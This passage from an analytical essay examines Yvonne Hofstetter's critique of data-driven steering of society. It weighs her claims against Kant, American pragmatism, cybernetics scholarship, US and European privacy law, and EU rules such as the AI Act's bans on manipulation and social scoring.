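The fourth premise also rests on Kant. In Hofstetter's reading, human beings differ from the rest of creation in having responsibility, conscience and morality. This makes a person a subject with rights and duties, while the rest of creation is an object. From human dignity she derives privacy, self-determination and the right to be left alone. She argues that the data industry denies the distinction between subject and object when it calls personal data the raw material of the 21st century. In her view, the industry treats people as a resource to exploit and as merchandise rather than customers.

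Kant's own rule is less strict than this contrast suggests. He forbade treating people *merely* as a means, which allows a baker to make a living from customers. A map service that sells advertising based on its users' movements also uses them as a means, but they get a map and may understand the bargain. Collecting data does not by itself turn anyone into an object. Hofstetter's charge is much stronger where a company gets what it wants by bypassing people's judgement.

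Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this view, premise 4 is true of hidden steering but false of honest argument. That creates a problem for the whole chain because, on present evidence, the kind of influence that clearly violates self-determination is the weaker one. In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation had a large effect and the hidden arguments had a tiny one.

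Open persuasion isn't entirely free of this problem, though. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If listeners can't tell true reasons from false ones, being free to inspect those reasons is of little use to them.

### Why independence matters to a democracy

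Hofstetter supports the fifth premise by arguing that surveillance gives someone the power to enforce conformity, which ends the plurality that democracy depends on. Helbing and colleagues add the more technical argument that a population can solve problems better than any central computer, but only if individuals search for information and decide independently of each other.

A standard result in statistics explains why. Suppose *n* people estimate some quantity, each with a typical error of *σ*, and the errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of their average is *σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]. With 10,000 people, a typical error of 10 and no correlation, the average is typically off by only 0.1. If the correlation is just 0.1, it is off by about 3.2, and adding more people hardly helps because averaging cancels out individual errors but not shared ones. So a weak influence that pushes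 everyone the same way can harm a collective judgement more than its effect on any single person would suggest.

Voters have never been independent in this sense. They follow parties, newspapers and their families, and an election also settles what people want, which is not a matter of estimating a fact. The manifesto's signatories would reply that those influences compete. They worry about a single search engine with around 90% of the European market, because no rival would cancel out its bias. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about the suppliers of persuasive AI, who could decide which positions their models argue for.

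### One goal for everybody

Scott's problem of setting a target for Ai also comes up in the manifesto, where Helbing and colleagues deny that any method can find the right one. The target could be national income or sustainability, length of life or satisfaction with life. A programmer could combine all of these in a score such as *a* × income + *b* × life expectancy + *c* × satisfaction, but somebody would have to choose *a*, *b* and *c*, and that choice is a large part of what politics is about.

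The signatories also argue that improving one area almost inevitably makes another worse. Fitness wristbands, for example, might reduce heart disease but lead to more hip operations. The signatories cite the 2009 swine flu vaccination campaign too, after which some vaccinated people developed narcolepsy, and call it fortunate that more people didn't get the vaccine. They don't weigh those cases against the illness the vaccine prevented, so they are themselves judging by a single number.

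They use China's "Citizen Score" as a warning. As they describe it, every citizen would receive a points total based on internet use, political good behaviour and the conduct of friends, and this total would determine credit terms, jobs and travel visas. They relied on press reports from 2015, and Hesse was still describing a nationwide points system in the making in 2020. Vincent Brussee of the Berlin institute MERICS argued in 2022 that the nationwide score was a myth. China had a patchwork of blacklists and regulatory records, much of it about companies, and some local experiments with points.

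The correction removes the manifesto's best example of a society controlled through one number. The blacklists were still harmful, since people who ignored court judgments could lose the right to buy plane tickets. But somebody turned away at the airport knows the state is coercing him, so Premise 3 doesn't apply to him. The objection to his treatment is the older one against arbitrary punishment.

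### Remote control that misses its target

The manifesto appears to contradict itself. Helbing and colleagues warn that algorithms increasingly control people remotely and that whoever owns the technology could gain power through nudging. Yet a few paragraphs earlier, they write that attempts to "optimise" opinion fail because the problem is too complex, and that nobody knows how to use the "digital magic wand" properly. Hofstetter's book has a similar tension. Scott has no doubt that an AI can learn to influence society politically, but later chapter titles refer to the beat of a butterfly's wing and "the mathematics of collapse".

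The two claims are compatible if influence is different from control. Suppose a government wants 60% support for a policy that has been stuck at 50%. Each month it can move opinion by exactly the gap it sees, which is far more power than any experiment has found, but its survey figures are always a month old. In the first month it raises support to 60%. The next survey figure is still 50%, so it pushes again, and support reaches 70%. From then on the monthly figures run 70, 60, 50, 50, 60, 70 and so on, never settling at 60% even though the government can move opinion by as much as it intends.

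Real societies are harder to steer than this, because people react to being steered. Nosthoff and Maschewski cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that intervention often has unforeseen effects that later corrections can hardly contain. A policymaker can then only send signals, watch what happens and send different ones.

Failed control can therefore also do harm. Helbing and colleagues describe how personalised suggestions could reinforce what each group already believes until the groups no longer understand one another, without anyone intending it. Resentment of minorities could grow out of control in the same way, and because the effects appear late, they would be hard to undo. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it is an argument against reckless influence and no longer supports the picture of citizens who do what a distant controller wants.

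Complexity is also less of an obstacle to someone with a modest aim. Winning a close election requires a small shift among undecided voters on one day, regardless of where opinion goes afterwards. For society as a whole, the signatories recommend distributed control, which they say often works better than central control even for a city's traffic lights. A traffic light that responds to the cars in front of it still forms a feedback loop, but it doesn't need a central controller who knows where all the drivers ought to go.

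## Silicon Valley's view of the human being and Hofstetter's European answer

Hofstetter thinks Silicon Valley regards people as a flow to measure and move along, which is how an engineer programming a traffic light can treat cars without drivers objecting. She thinks Europeans import this view of the human being along with American phones and software.

### Homo informaticus

In the chapter that follows Scott's thoughts, Hofstetter writes that the free, self-determined human being of the Enlightenment is growing old and that *Homo informaticus*, a digitised human who is merely a neuro-biochemical machine, is taking over. If people are only machines and society is just another algorithm, someone will eventually see room for improvement in both and regard a steered society as the mathematically correct thing to build. The chapter is partly fiction, but Hofstetter makes a similar charge in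 her own voice in her 2017 column, where she calls the optimised human being the religion of big data.

This reasoning has a gap, because biochemistry doesn't determine what target people should be steered towards, just as the physics of a room doesn't determine the thermostat's setting. A biologist can believe that people are entirely machines and also that nobody may interfere with them without their consent. Belief in the immortal soul didn't stop a sixteenth-century inquisitor from feeling entitled to steer people by force. Hofstetter's argument needs a different belief, that whoever has the best data may choose the target for everybody else.

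Her evidence that Silicon Valley holds either belief is mostly impressionistic. She describes Steve Jobs on stage as a guru steering his sect, and the Burning Man festival in the Nevada desert and a luxury version for entrepreneurs, where people ask what will come after democracy and capitalism. Scott asks much the same question, though he wants to save democracy. The column also quotes Elon Musk, who called artificial intelligence a demon and the greatest existential threat to humanity, so at least one of the industry's leaders did not share its supposed beliefs.

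### Creative destruction

Hofstetter says Silicon Valley's declared aim is "creative destruction", and remarks that this is still destruction. The phrase comes from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who used it in 1942 to describe how new products and methods keep displacing old ones under capitalism. In his account, companies that succeed this way can easily be displaced later.

Hofstetter describes the industry rather differently. She writes that investors expect a start-up to become a monopolist, and that a platform with millions of users attracts more and then keeps them. Her stronger complaint is that creative destruction stops once companies such as Google become dominant.

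Hofstetter has better evidence that these companies disregard rules. The column mentions Uber's possible violations of German trade and passenger transport law, and a report that 72% of Airbnb's offers in New York counted as illegal. But New York's rules are American, so the Airbnb example fits badly with her idea that such businesses come from an American understanding of law.

### "Good is what is useful"

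Hofstetter traces the industry's values to American pragmatism, a philosophical movement she dates to about 120 years before her column. She summarises it as holding that whatever is useful to people is good, that financial success is the most useful thing, and that maximising profit therefore justifies everything.

The date is about right. William James introduced pragmatism to the public in an 1898 lecture at Berkeley and credited the idea to his friend Charles Peirce. Peirce had proposed making ideas clear by working out what practical difference it would make if they were true, which has nothing to do with profit. To call a diamond hard, for example, is to say that most other things won't scratch it.

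Hofstetter's first step has some basis in James's writing. He wrote about the "cash-value" of ideas, and in *Pragmatism* (1907) he called the right "only the expedient in the way of our behaving". In an 1891 essay on ethics, he argued that the good consists of satisfying demands that somebody actually makes.

The rest does not, because by "expedient" James meant expedient in the long run and on the whole, and he counted everybody's demands, including those of people with no money. In the 1891 essay, he imagined a world in which millions are happy on condition that one lost soul lives in lonely torture, and he expected his readers to find that bargain hideous. In a 1906 letter to H. G. Wells, he called the worship of success, with its "squalid cash interpretation", America's national disease.

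John Dewey is even harder to fit into her summary. He complained in 1931 that politics was the shadow big business cast on society. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he wrote that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Hofstetter could have cited this as a good argument against Scott's machine, which would have to learn from citizens what their problems are.

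Many entrepreneurs may well be pragmatic in the everyday sense of doing whatever works. Hofstetter does disagree with the philosophers, but on a different point. Dewey thought people should revise their values in light of experience, whereas she relies on the first article of Germany's constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable and which no parliamentary majority may abolish.

### Liberty and dignity

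In *Das Ende der Demokratie*, Hofstetter argues that the worldview behind Silicon Valley's products rests on the American constitution. She says Europeans made dignity the supreme basic right, which secures people's control over their image, name and reputation. Americans, in her account, put liberty first, meaning freedom from regulation and state coercion, and concluded that markets must be free, including the market in personal data. In credit, for example, she says Americans traded consumers' data without restriction long before big data.

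That has not been true since 1970, when Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The act limits who may obtain a credit report and for what purpose, and lets consumers see their files and dispute errors. The German state of Hesse passed the world's first general data protection law in the same month.

Other parts of American law also resemble Hofstetter's views. She counts the right to be left alone among the freedoms that follow from dignity, but two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, made that phrase famous in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1890. They based the right on an "inviolate personality". Montana's 1972 constitution declares that the dignity of the human being is inviolable. That year, voters in California, where Silicon Valley is, added privacy to the inalienable rights in their state's constitution. Illinois has restricted the collection of fingerprints and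 face scans since 2008, and Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law.

Still, she has a point about the country as a whole. Congress had passed no general privacy law when she wrote, so protection depended on the state and the industry. A hospital had to protect a patient's heart rate data, but the maker of a fitness wristband might not have to. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, ruling that it violated free speech. The ruling comes close to the constitutional protection for data trading that she describes. The legal scholar James Whitman drew much the same contrast between dignity and liberty in 2004, but treated it as a difference of degree.

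Europe isn't uniform either. Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, keeps files on most adults and generally does not need their consent. When Hofstetter claims that the great German philosophers saw unregulated markets as a threat to self-determination, she leaves out Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wrote a book in favour of a minimal state.

### From Wiener to the Whole Earth Catalog

Hofstetter's account of Silicon Valley has so far drawn on capitalism and constitutional law, but not on cybernetics. Silicon Valley is historically linked to cybernetics through the Californian counterculture, which she sketches in her scene about Jobs. In *How cybernetics connects computing, counterculture, and design*, Dubberly and Pangaro (2015) name the people involved.

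The central figure is the publisher Stewart Brand. In the early 1960s he worked with New York artists who were reading Wiener closely. Later the anthropologist Gregory Bateson introduced him to Heinz von Foerster, who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. In 1968 Brand published the first *Whole Earth Catalog*, which reviewed books and tools for people who wanted to live independently. Its opening pages recommended works on cybernetics. That year he also operated a camera at Douglas Engelbart's demonstration of an interactive computer system, which introduced much of what people now see on a screen. Jobs later called the catalogue one of the bibles of his generation and compared it to a paperback Google.

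The contacts were real, but they aren't evidence of what anyone believed. The catalogue promised readers the power to educate themselves and shape their own surroundings, which is nearly the opposite of steering them from above. If Silicon Valley inherited a view of the human being from Brand, it was probably that individuals with good tools can do without authorities. That view is much closer to the liberty Hofstetter describes than to *Homo informaticus*.

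### Paul's defence of the cyberneticians

Paul (2018), in *Anti-Aufklärung?*, objects to the way German critics use the word "cybernetics" and answers three of them. Richard David Precht had said that Silicon Valley's view of the human being was that of cybernetics, not of the Enlightenment. The educationalist Matthias Burchardt had told a state parliament that cybernetics was a war technology and that people had been trying to steer open societies with it since the 1940s. The media theorist Ralf Lankau had written that cyberneticians degrade the human being to a faulty construction.

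Paul replies that these critics ignore second-order cybernetics. A first-order cybernetician studies how the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees. A second-order cybernetician also asks who chose 20 degrees, and includes that person in the description. According to Dubberly and Pangaro, von Foerster concluded from this that people who can set their own purposes are autonomous and therefore responsible for what they do.

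In a 1971 speech, von Foerster accused schools of trying to turn children into predictable citizens. He later proposed a rule modelled on Kant's ethics, that one should always act to increase the number of choices. Paul contrasts this with Facebook, which filters what its users see and so makes choices for them. He adds, citing the historian Albert Müller, that quite a few cyberneticians considered themselves left-wing, liberal or even anarchist. The American military paid for most of von Foerster's laboratory. But when Congress restricted such funding to research with a military purpose, he freely said that his had none, and the laboratory lost its money and closed.

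Paul doesn't name Hofstetter, but some of his criticism applies to her. Her chapter title calling cybernetics "the science of manipulation" is unfair to von Foerster, who wanted people to be less predictable. The objection doesn't affect most of her argument, which concerns what companies do with sensors, analysis and control. She makes the same argument in the column without the word "cybernetics". Paul also describes the platforms as centralised systems that vacuum up data in one direction and send out selected information in the other. He thinks critics weaken their own position by attacking a science that could have helped them.

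The cyberneticians' own politics are a weaker defence. Stafford Beer, a British cybernetician who helped Chile's socialist government manage its factories in the early 1970s, held that the purpose of a system is what it does. By that standard, it matters little whether the cyberneticians were anarchists.

Von Foerster's rule also has a problem, because counting the options doesn't settle who is making the choice. Hofstetter's column inadvertently exposes this when she blames people's readiness to let somebody else decide partly on an almost endless universe of alternatives. A video service with 10,000 films offers far more choices than one with 50, but most customers may pick from the first row on the screen, which the company chooses. In her book, Hofstetter makes a related distinction between a consumer's freedom to choose among products and a citizen's freedom.

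### "Like air"

Anna-Verena Nosthoff's *Kybernetik und Kritik*, which began as a doctoral thesis at Freiburg, makes the most thorough case that cybernetics still matters. Nosthoff argues that today's technical structures are cybernetic and are also ways of governing people. She opens with a 2014 tweet in which Alex Pentland, a data scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained that the word had disappeared there because cybernetics is everywhere, like air.

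Pentland is a good witness because he spent decades studying how communication technology could be used to analyse and change human behaviour. But if the disappearance of cybernetics is a sign of its success, it is hard to say what would count against the thesis. Paul takes it as a reason for doubt that two well-known American critics of Silicon Valley, Franklin Foer and Michael Lynch, never use the word "cybernetics" in their books, but Nosthoff could take the same fact as confirmation.

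A better test is how a system works. A feed that records what each user clicks and adjusts the next page to get more clicks is a feedback loop. This supports Nosthoff's description of the present, even if the feed's programmers never heard of Wiener.

She writes in her introduction that cybernetics alone can't explain digital society, which also depends on financial markets, neoliberal ideas and what states do or fail to do. The investor Marc Andreessen cites a 1943 paper on artificial nerve cells in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", but in her interview with the Institute of Network Cultures she calls the reference "entirely superficial". She does think it significant that Musk has described his platform X as a cybernetic superintelligence.

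Nosthoff also disagrees with Paul about second-order cybernetics. In her view, it always starts from the system and returns to it, while ethics has to start from another person, whom no system fully captures. Her position is closer to Hofstetter's idea of dignity than anything in von Foerster. Nosthoff calls nudging a "neo-cybernetic technique" that treats political problems as problems of adaptation and ignores their causes. For example, moving fruit to eye level in a canteen doesn't change its price.

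### Her remedies and the law in force

Rabe lists three of Hofstetter's proposals from 2016: a wider right to sue over machines, an end to the economy of free services, and a second, public internet in Europe. A fourth, *digitales Umgebungsrecht* (roughly "law for the digital environment"), appears in a chapter title of *Das Ende der Demokratie*. Rabe found her trust in European politics almost touching and linked it to the tax case against Apple, in which the European Commission had just ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion from the company. The EU's highest court upheld the order in 2024, so her trust was justified, though the case took eight years.

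The EU has partly expanded the right to sue. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove one. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not being steered into a purchase or a vote. The Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate law on AI liability in 2025. EU law therefore protects people better against a faulty factory robot than against manipulation, which is roughly the reverse of Hofstetter's priorities.

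In her column, Hofstetter demanded that companies disclose what they do with people's data, how long they keep it and whether they sell it. The General Data Protection Regulation has required most of this since 2018. Free services that depend on personal data remain legal. In 2023 Meta began offering Europeans a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying a monthly fee. The Commission fined it €200 million in 2025 for not offering a free version that used less personal data. Requiring such a version seems better than Hofstetter's remedy, because people with little money would lose access if every service charged a fee. She also wanted a right to digital abstinence without discrimination. The EU's law on digital identity wallets includes such a right, as it forbids putting people who don't use the wallets at a disadvantage.

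Europe has no second, public internet. Nosthoff mentions the Fediverse, a group of independently run social networks that can exchange messages, as a possible starting point. A public network would reduce dependence on a few American companies, but somebody would have to run it. In her column, Hofstetter suspects that surveillance and power were part of the German government's reason for wanting an electronic road toll, which would record drivers' routes. A public internet would therefore need strong protection against the same government.

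The fourth remedy is the most interesting because it would use the industry's own method. In the Scott chapter, Hofstetter warns of harm if developers fail to build rules that serve society into AI. A rule in software can prevent harm, whereas a court usually acts afterwards. But a car that can't exceed the speed limit also prevents its driver from choosing to speed, even in an emergency. This danger is smaller if the built-in rules bind companies. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. This gives users another choice, as von Foerster recommended.

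The EU's AI Act comes closest to Hofstetter's central complaint. Its Article 5 bans certain manipulative, exploitative and social-control practices, and has done so since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. One ban covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. But it applies only if the technique materially distorts behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

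These conditions fit a chatbot that tricks a customer into a ruinous investment better than they fit Hofstetter's worry about democracy. Suppose a company's software covertly moves ten million voters by one percentage point each, about the effect in the eight-week chatbot experiment. It would be hard to find one voter who had suffered significant harm, yet the combined effect could decide a close election. The act does classify AI for influencing voters as high-risk, and so requires testing and human oversight.

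Another ban covers social scoring by companies as well as states. It applies when a score based on people's behaviour or personality leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A car insurer can charge more for bad driving, but a landlord who rejected tenants because of their driving scores would probably break the law. The ban would cover the "Citizen Score" as the Digital Manifesto described it.

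In 2026 the EU amended the act, adding two prohibitions to Article 5 and keeping the bans on manipulation and social scoring (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The new prohibitions took effect on 2 December and cover AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The amendment also postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). High-risk uses include credit scoring and health insurance pricing, two of the practices that worried Hofstetter in 2016.
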